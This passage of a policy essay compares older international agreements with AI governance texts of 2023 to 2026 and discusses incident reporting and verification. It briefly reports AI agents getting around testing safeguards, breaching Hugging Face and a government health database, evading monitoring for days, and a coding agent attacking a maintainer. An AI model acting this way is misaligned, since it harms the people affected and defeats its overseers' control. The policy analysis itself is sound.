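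Because states adopted the laws at different times, Romanosky and colleagues could estimate their effect by comparing changes in identity theft in states that had adopted a law with changes over the same period in states that had not. They used reports that victims had made to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009, grouped into six-month periods, and adjusted for differences in income, unemployment, population and other kinds of fraud. In the published paper, they conclude that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. In an earlier draft, they estimated a 5.7% reduction, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7% to 9.8%, so the true effect could be quite small.

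Many victims never report identity theft, and those who do often can't say how the thief got their details. The researchers therefore had to measure all reported identity theft and assume that the laws affected only the part caused by breaches. A new law may also make people more likely to report a theft, which would hide some of its benefit. Counting breaches instead wouldn't solve the problem, because companies disclose more of them once the law requires it.

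Later studies disagree. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, compared each state with a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar path before its law took effect. The study found that basic notification laws reduced identity theft reports by 5.55% on average, but reports rose in some states. Kesari also cites a study by Greenwood and Vaaler that found no effect on identity theft or the number of breaches.

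The details of the laws seem to matter. In Kesari's analysis, reports fell by 9.58% where companies also had to notify a state regulator, and by 9.32% where the law set a deadline. They rose by 4.91% where companies had to disclose even breaches they judged unlikely to harm anyone. This may be because people pay less attention when they receive too many notices, though the study can't establish that. A regulator probably handles many reports better than a consumer does, which is a reason to send AI incident reports to an authority with trained staff.

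Fear of losing customers may not be what makes these laws work. In 2014 hackers stole 56 million card numbers from the retailer Home Depot. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) compared debit card sales over 20 weeks at 188 Home Depot stores within three miles of a Lowe's, its main competitor, and 114 stores with no Lowe's that close. If angry customers had switched, sales should have fallen more at the stores near a Lowe's, but the study found no such difference. It covered one company over a short period, and home improvement customers may be unusually forgiving. Even so, supporters of AI disclosure shouldn't assume that the public will punish a company for what it discloses.

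Congress has not followed the states in passing a general privacy or breach notification law. Breach proposals failed in 2011 and 2014, and broader privacy bills later stalled, largely over whether to override state laws and let individuals sue. Some states went beyond disclosure. Since 2010, for example, Massachusetts has required companies to encrypt personal data on laptops. Disclosure has therefore led to stronger rules in some states, but after more than twenty years there is still no general national limit on what companies may do with personal data.

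### A federal reporting law still waiting for its rule

Congress eventually required companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, to report cyber incidents. The government had relied on voluntary reports until two major attacks exposed how little it knew, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). In one, discovered in 2020, hackers reached government networks through software made by SolarWinds. In the other, in 2021, criminals forced Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major fuel pipeline.

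The president signed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in March 2022. It requires companies to report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. But companies don't have to comply until CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, issues a final rule. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) puts the deadline for that rule in autumn 2025. CISA missed it, and officials said they would adjust their plans after an industry backlash, according to The Record's *CISA official says CIRCIA cyber reporting update is 'weeks' away*.

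CISA sent the final rule to the White House on October 1, 2026. According to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026), the rule was still under review on November 10, and only federal civilian agencies had to report to CISA at that time. The law's main reporting requirement had not taken effect more than four and a half years after the law passed. Many commenters on the draft rule wanted it to cover fewer companies, impose less work and fit better with other federal requirements. These concerns are reasonable, since American companies already face dozens of cyber reporting requirements. But the delay shows that opponents can keep contesting a reporting duty after losing the vote in Congress. The FRONTIER Act could face the same problem because it would leave important details of AI oversight to a federal department.

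### Climate: binding limits that did not last

Governments moved quickly from climate reporting to binding limits. The 1992 UN climate convention required its members to report their greenhouse gas emissions. Industrialised countries also agreed to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but this wasn't enforceable. At a 1995 meeting in Berlin, members agreed to negotiate firm targets by 1997, and they did so in the Kyoto Protocol that year.

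The Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to cut their emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. Expert teams reviewed their figures, and a committee could rule on compliance. A country that missed its target would have to make up the shortfall, plus 30% of it, in the next period. This was a hard agreement in Abbott and colleagues' terms.

The Kyoto Protocol did not hold the largest emitters to emissions limits. In July 1997, before the text was finished, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that would bind industrialised countries but set no limits for developing ones. The protocol did that, and the United States never ratified it. Canada ratified it but let its emissions grow far above its target, then announced its withdrawal in December 2011, when its government estimated that buying enough credits to comply would cost about C$14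 billion. The penalty for missing a target applied only to countries that stayed in the protocol. Japan and Russia declined new targets for the second period, which ran from 2013 to 2020. The amendment that set those targets took effect on the period's final day.

The countries that stayed for the whole first period all complied, some by buying credits from others. But in Russia and much of Eastern Europe, emissions had already collapsed along with communist-era industry, so those countries had to do little to meet their targets. Global carbon dioxide emissions rose by more than a third between 1997 and 2012. Downs and colleagues' warning about high compliance rates applies here, because most of the countries that would have found the limits hardest to meet were outside the treaty.

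Almost every country joined the 2015 Paris Agreement because each could choose its own emissions target. Countries must submit a target, replace it every five years and, in most cases, report on their progress every two years. Experts then review the reports. Countries have no legal duty to meet their targets, and the compliance committee can't punish them. The negotiators chose these terms partly because a binding target would probably have needed the US Senate's approval. For the same reason, they changed "shall" to "should" on the last day in a sentence about rich countries' emissions cuts.

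Reporting duties in climate agreements now cover far more countries than Kyoto's targets did, but limits on emissions have become voluntary. Countries are bound by the reporting duties only while they remain members. The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, most recently in January 2026, and President Trump announced the same month that it would leave the 1992 convention too.

Setting a date for negotiating limits worked less well for Kyoto than for the ozone talks. The Berlin deadline produced a treaty on time, much as the Vienna resolution had, but it couldn't make reluctant countries join. The reports were still useful, because negotiators needed figures for 1990 to set national targets, and outsiders can now use official data to check whether a government is on course to meet its own promise.

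### Comparing the two groups

The table compares these cases with the three from the previous section on six conditions that might explain why some agreements led to lasting limits. The entries are judgements, and several could reasonably be different.

| Agreement and outcome | Can outsiders verify it? | Affordable substitutes | Support from leading firms | Shock | Standing body with a review date | Penalties for outsiders |
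|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ozone**: limits, later tightened | Yes, few producers | In sight, at a higher price | Yes, from 1986 | Ozone hole | Yes | Trade limits |
| **Nuclear safeguards**: inspected limits | Yes for declared material, harder for secret sites | Allies' protection, for some states | Mixed | Iraq's secret programme | Yes | Limits on nuclear supplies |
| **European forces**: inspected limits that later collapsed | Yes, tanks are hard to hide | Cuts saved money | Not relevant | Change of Soviet leadership | Follow-up meetings, often unproductive | None |
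| **Biological weapons**: a ban, but no inspections | Poorly | Other weapons | Drug companies wary | Soviet programme, anthrax letters | Yes, but consensus needed | None |
| **US data security**: disclosure, with limits in some states | Partly, since companies miss breaches | Better security, at a cost | Split | ChoicePoint, SolarWinds | No general federal one | State laws cover outside firms that hold residents' data |
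| **Climate**: binding limits, then voluntary ones | Mostly | Expensive in 1997, much cheaper since | Split | None as sudden | Yes | None in the treaties |

Ozone is the only case that meets all six conditions, so it is a poor basis for predicting what will happen where only two or three hold. It is also the most successful case, and advocates of starting with modest agreements often cite it.

Ease of verification best distinguishes the agreements that led to stronger rules from those that stayed at exchanging information. Countries went on to accept limits with inspections when outsiders could count factories, nuclear material or tanks, but not when inspectors would have had to judge the purpose of laboratory work. Climate is the main exception, because analysts can estimate most carbon dioxide emissions from records of fuel use, yet the binding limits still failed. A country may still reject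 a limit it expects to be expensive, even if violations would be easy to detect.

The other conditions have clearer exceptions. The biological weapons agreement stayed at exchanging information despite repeated shocks and a conference roughly every five years, so neither is enough to produce stronger rules. The European forces treaty had no penalties for countries that didn't join, so governments can agree to deep cuts without such penalties, at least when the main parties already want to cut. Support from companies helped the ozone agreement, but it can't explain the European forces treaty.

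Six cases can't establish a general rule. Six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways, and the table contains at most six of those combinations. Some patterns may also be luck. A condition that has no connection with the outcome, and an even chance of being met in each case, would still match all six outcomes one time in 64. Someone who tried six such conditions would find at least one perfect match about 9% of the time, and someone who tried 20 would find one about 27% of the time. The cases also aren't fully independent, since the end of the Cold War affected three of them. Hindsight can bias the table too, since it is tempting to call an event a shock only if something followed from it.

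Forty years of biological declarations without inspections show that exchanging information doesn't reliably lead to verification, and Kyoto shows that binding limits can follow reporting within five years and still not last. A few cases like these can disprove a general rule, but they can't show how likely a new reporting agreement is to lead to limits. To estimate that, researchers would need to list the information-only agreements from some past period, whether or not they were famous or successful, and follow each one for the same number of years.

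## What governments have agreed on AI across borders

Governments have now made several agreements on AI, the oldest of them three years ago. The table lists the main ones roughly from hardest to softest. Only the first is legally binding. None of the others gives an outside body any authority, so their order depends mostly on how precisely they specify what members will do.

| Agreement | Who joined | What members promise | Who checks |
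|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | Countries that ratify it; early signatories included the US, the UK and the EU | To keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | A conference of members receives self-reports |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 companies | To publish a safety framework and hold back models whose risks are too high | Nobody |
| Hiroshima reporting framework, 2025 | 20 organisations in the first round | To answer a public questionnaire | Nobody; the OECD publishes the answers |
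| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | 9 countries and 9 companies | To build shutdown mechanisms, disclose risks and share information | Nobody |
| US-China incident channel, September 2026 | 2 governments | To set up a line for AI incidents and keep talking | Nobody |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | To identify risks together | Nobody |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission | Little; it is mostly a list of requests | Nobody |
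| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | US and China | To keep humans involved in military decisions, by an American official's account | Nobody |

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation, separate from the EU. A country that ratifies its AI convention can largely choose how to comply and may leave out national security. The country must report on its own compliance within two years of joining and periodically after that. Like the Convention on Nuclear Safety, the AI convention is legally binding but imprecise, and it relies on self-reports. It doesn't require countries to tell one another about incidents involving frontier models. The EU's AI Act goes much further, but the EU has its own court and officials to enforce it.

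### Bletchley and Seoul

The British government invited the United States, China and 25 other countries to Bletchley Park in November 2023. Together they signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, and agreed to study the risks jointly. The summit led to a shared scientific assessment, the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, but created no duty to report anything. The consensus proved fragile in February 2025, when the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement of a later summit in Paris.

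Companies promised more at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen signed at first and four joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the February 2025 summit, to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, the research group METR counted 12 published policies, including a draft from xAI.

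Most signatories therefore kept the promise that was easiest to check. It is much harder to tell whether they have kept the promise to hold back dangerous models, because each company sets its own threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it.

Even the simpler promises are open to dispute. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them. The commitments set no deadline for publishing test results and give no one the job of settling such disputes.

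Seoul is nevertheless the clearest case of an international promise on AI turning into law. Sixteen months after the summit, California required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the EU's Code of Practice contains a similar duty. But both jurisdictions already had legislatures and prosecutors. The new rules also mostly turn a promise to disclose into a duty to disclose, which is the milder kind of hardening. California requires a company to respect a risk threshold only if the company has written one into its own framework.

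### Two kinds of report at the OECD

In 2023 the G7 governments agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through the Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD began collecting reports on how organisations apply the code in February 2025. Participating organisations answer the same questions on seven subjects, including how they identify risks, secure their models and manage incidents. The first round produced 20 reports, some from leading American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and others from Japanese technology companies and much smaller firms.

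The reports are easier to compare than safety frameworks because all participants answer the same questions, while each company writes its safety framework in its own format. But the OECD doesn't verify the answers, and they describe procedures more than events. A company could explain in detail how it would handle an incident without disclosing a recent one.

In February 2025, the OECD published a common format for reporting AI incidents. The form has 29 items, such as what happened, when it happened and how severe the harm was, but only seven are compulsory. Companies don't have to file it with the OECD. Governments are meant to use the form in their own systems, so that officials in one country can understand a report written in another. No government has to adopt it or share the reports it receives.

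### The Call for Control

The summer's incidents brought heads of government back to the subject. On September 21, 2026, exactly two months after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, a group led by Norway and Finland published the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It mentions AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and gained access to real-world systems, and it contains three requests:

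1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

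The word "mandatory" is weaker than it sounds, because it appears in a list of things companies should develop and no government commits to passing a law that requires the tests. The third request is the most ambitious because it links verification to a trigger for collective action, but the signatories ask UN members only to explore it.

Reports differ on how many countries signed. The Finnish president's page lists 22 people, including Finland's president and prime minister and the president of the European Commission, which makes 20 countries plus the Commission. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), a Finnish-language press release, also gives 20 countries. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries plus the Commission a day later. Another country may have joined overnight,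 since the statement was open to further endorsements, or the higher figure may count Finland twice.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Most of the developers the statement is about are American or Chinese, so the governments with the most direct power over them made no promise.

Two days later, on September 23, the UN Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the American and Chinese positions there as opposites. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". If the American government keeps to that view, it will oppose gradually turning modest agreements into stronger rules, as many of their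 supporters hope to do. The same day, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

### The Paris Declaration

Seven weeks later, on November 9, nine countries, including France, Japan and Britain, and nine companies signed a second text. The Élysée published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Government of the Netherlands published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway had also signed the Call for Control, so at least 24 countries have now signed one or both texts. The companies include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI or any Chinese developer.

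The wording is much stronger for some measures than for others. Developers "commit" to disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use. But their commitment to support independent evaluation applies only where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. OpenAI had already called for common global reporting standards, and this part of the text would add some common measurements.

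The wording on incidents is weaker. The signatories say they are committed to information sharing and early warning in general, but they "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way and sharing timely information about serious ones, including warning signs, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Elsewhere in the declaration, they describe tangible and immediate results on incident reporting as urgent. Nearly every expert surveyed in 2023 endorsed incident reporting, so it is surprising that 18 willing signatories could not agree on a form, a deadline or a recipient.

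The declaration goes further on shutdown than the American state laws, none of which includes the duty that SB 1047 would have imposed. Companies can accept such a duty more easily when nobody can fine them for neglecting it. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text cannot be enforced. The complaint is fair, since the declaration provides no inspector, penalty or date for checking progress. The declaration might still become useful if a legislature later copied the shutdown clause, as California did with the safety frameworks promised at Seoul.

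Smaller groups of countries are also making their own arrangements. Three days after the Paris meeting, Britain and Norway published the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which covers AI security, international governance, defence and computing power.

### What Washington and Beijing put in writing

The United States and China held one round of official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but little followed in public. They reached a more definite agreement during President Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. The White House published its version of the terms in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, quotes both.

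The White House and Chinese versions both include a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November (in November, in the Chinese version), and a communication channel for incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the same terms. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese versions call it AI. This difference hardly matters in practice.

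Neither version explains when to use the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it isn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. A Chinese or American official who learned that an AI agent had escaped from a laboratory in their own country could say nothing without breaking any published term. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

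People have compared the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963. A treaty banning most nuclear tests followed within two months, but negotiations on a test ban had begun in 1958, so the hotline probably contributed little. The AI channel lacks an agreed definition of when to use it. Washington and Moscow took eight years to agree on one, promising in 1971 to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. The US and China could perhaps move faster, because American agencies already have a published definition of a "control incident", though China has not accepted it.

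The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, reports that no written statement released after the talks mentions this agreement. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, quotes China's account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", which could mean the same thing or something much vaguer.

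*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. It could mean that a person approves every strike, or only the plan under which an AI system chooses targets. Outsiders could hardly verify either. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi reached a narrower understanding that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published it. If Bessent's account is right, the new understanding covers far more decisions, but it is less well documented.

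### When one country should tell another

A channel for reporting AI incidents between countries needs a rule for deciding which national incidents to share. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. It has eight criteria and draws on rules from public health, finance, cybersecurity and nuclear safety. An official works through the criteria in order and reaches one of three results. "Escalate" means the incident needs international coordination, "alert" means other countries should get information or help, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

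The Hugging Face breach is not one of their examples, but enough is public about it to try the method.

| Criterion | Question | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did AI help to cause it? | Yes |
| 2 | Do existing rules exclude it, for example as military? | No |
| 3 | Did it involve help with weapons of mass destruction, stolen model weights or loss of the developer's control? | Arguably loss of control, since OpenAI's monitoring took eight days to raise an alert |
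| 4 | Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? | Possibly, since other OpenAI agents had also acted on outside websites |
| 5 | Was there severe harm of a recognised kind? | Probably not; the agents obtained a limited amount of private data |
| 6 | Does containing it need several countries? | No; Hugging Face stopped it alone |
| 7 | Did it do irreversible damage across borders? | None known |
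| 8 | Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere? | Yes; other developers run similar tests |

Answering yes to the third question is enough to escalate, even if no one has been harmed. Anyone who thinks OpenAI never really lost control would answer no, continue to the last question and send an alert. Gomez and colleagues' results show how uncertain this judgement is. They recommended only an alert for a case in which a coding agent, apparently acting on its own, publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. Still, either answer would have led to other governments being told about the breach, while SB 53 almost certainly required no report.

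Gomez and colleagues tested the method on ten incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. They chose the incidents to cover different dangers, so the proportions don't show how much work a real channel would have. The method worked best on sudden, severe events in which AI clearly played a part, such as a Chinese-linked group's use of Claude for cyber-espionage in several countries.

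Some harms are serious only when counted together. At the peak of one episode, users of xAI's Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour without the consent of the people shown. No single image would have met the threshold, but the fourth criterion lets officials treat the images as one incident. EU rules already require banks to group computer failures that share a cause, whereas SB 53 measures catastrophic harm incident by incident.

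Other harms are continuous. OpenAI has estimated that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. If that number alone triggered a notice, companies would be filing notices constantly. Gomez and colleagues suggest reporting abnormal changes instead, much as banks watch for fraud losses above their usual level. Companies would first have to agree on what to count, and their current figures aren't comparable.

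The first criterion may be too strict. The method discarded an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI had helped. Confirmation can take months, and a warning about a weapon is most useful before then. Public health has a better rule for the worst cases. A country must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox, however it arose.

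Gomez and colleagues also point out that the developer is usually the first to see a danger but has the least reason to report it, a problem that no set of criteria can solve. A government can't warn its neighbours about a danger it doesn't know of, and most governments have no reliable way to find out. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) compared 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% of the countries (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The comparison would miss confidential arrangements, and it doesn't measure whether the ones it found work.

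The Conference is based in Beijing, and a Chinese researcher and a Cambridge researcher led the project together. Contributors came from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent as well as from European safety groups. The contributors recommend joint incident reporting and verification of safety commitments across borders. They don't speak for their governments or companies, but specialists in China and Europe can evidently agree on these measures.

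### How AI compares with the older cases

The ozone agreement fully met six conditions, and AI clearly meets only one of them, the occurrence of a shocking event. The break-ins of 2026 got the attention of heads of government within weeks. But they killed nobody and may fade from memory faster than Chernobyl did.

Several leading companies have signed the Paris text, and Amodei has asked for binding rules. But support is missing from major American developers and all the Chinese ones, and a company that holds back on its own would lose customers to them.

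Verification is also partly possible, depending on what governments want to limit. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the American state laws, would take about 32,000 chips running for three months if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Newer chips would reduce the number, but a data centre on that scale is hard to hide. It is much harder to see from outside what a company does with a model once it exists. The incidents of 2026 happened while companies were training or testing agents, and inspectors would not have detected any of them by counting chips. To check that kind of activity, inspectors would have to enter the company and read its records, which would also expose secrets that a rival country would want.

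The other three conditions are missing. No safer product is ready to replace frontier models, as substitutes were for CFCs. No standing body is required to review the rules by a set date, although a network of government testing institutes could become such a body. Countries face no penalty for staying outside the agreements. American limits on chip exports could serve as one, but they apply to China whatever it agrees to.

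This makes AI more like biological weapons than ozone. The comparison may be too pessimistic, since large training runs are easier to detect than a small laboratory. But the list also omits the most serious obstacle, which is that the American government says it does not want the result. A change in the American position would matter more than any of the three missing conditions, just as the change in Moscow did for the treaty on European forces.

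### The objection that there is no time

Some people accept that modest agreements can become stronger but think AI will advance too fast for that to happen in time. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most extreme version of this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect the first superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods to kill everyone. In their view, a reporting system helps people learn from accidents, but nobody would survive this one to learn from it. They want governments to ban work on such AI by treaty and monitor advanced chips.

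The argument also holds under less pessimistic assumptions. Negotiators agreed on the first cuts two and a half years after the ozone convention, the fastest of the older cases. At that pace, the agreements of September 2026 would lead to a text on limits in spring 2029, which would take effect around the middle of 2030. At the pace of the Stockholm rules on military exercises, the text would come in 2037. *AI 2027* and similar forecasts put the decisive events well before either date.

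If governments delay, a cap on large training runs could also become harder, perhaps impossible, to enforce. Inspectors could verify a cap now because such runs still need enormous data centres, but as training methods improve, developers will be able to build equally dangerous models with fewer chips.

The best reply is that a full treaty needs the consent of the same governments, and skipping modest measures doesn't help obtain it. Not offering the United States a hotline, for example, would not make it more willing to accept inspectors. Work on limits can also begin before the modest measures are finished. Governments can move quickly after a shock if someone has already done the technical work. After Chernobyl, negotiators drafted the Convention on Early Notification in about four weeks, with guidelines already written.

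This reply justifies only measures that prepare for a limit. Comparable test results would help, because a cap on dangerous abilities needs an agreed way to measure them. So would a register of large training runs and trials of inspection methods that don't expose secrets, but neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Declaration provides for these. A hotline with no agreed triggers does little to prepare for a limit. The reply also fails if the first serious accident is as bad as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, since there would be no later negotiation to prepare for.

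None of the texts from 2026 sets a date for negotiating limits, whereas the 1985 ozone conference did. The closest thing to one is a statement in September by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China.
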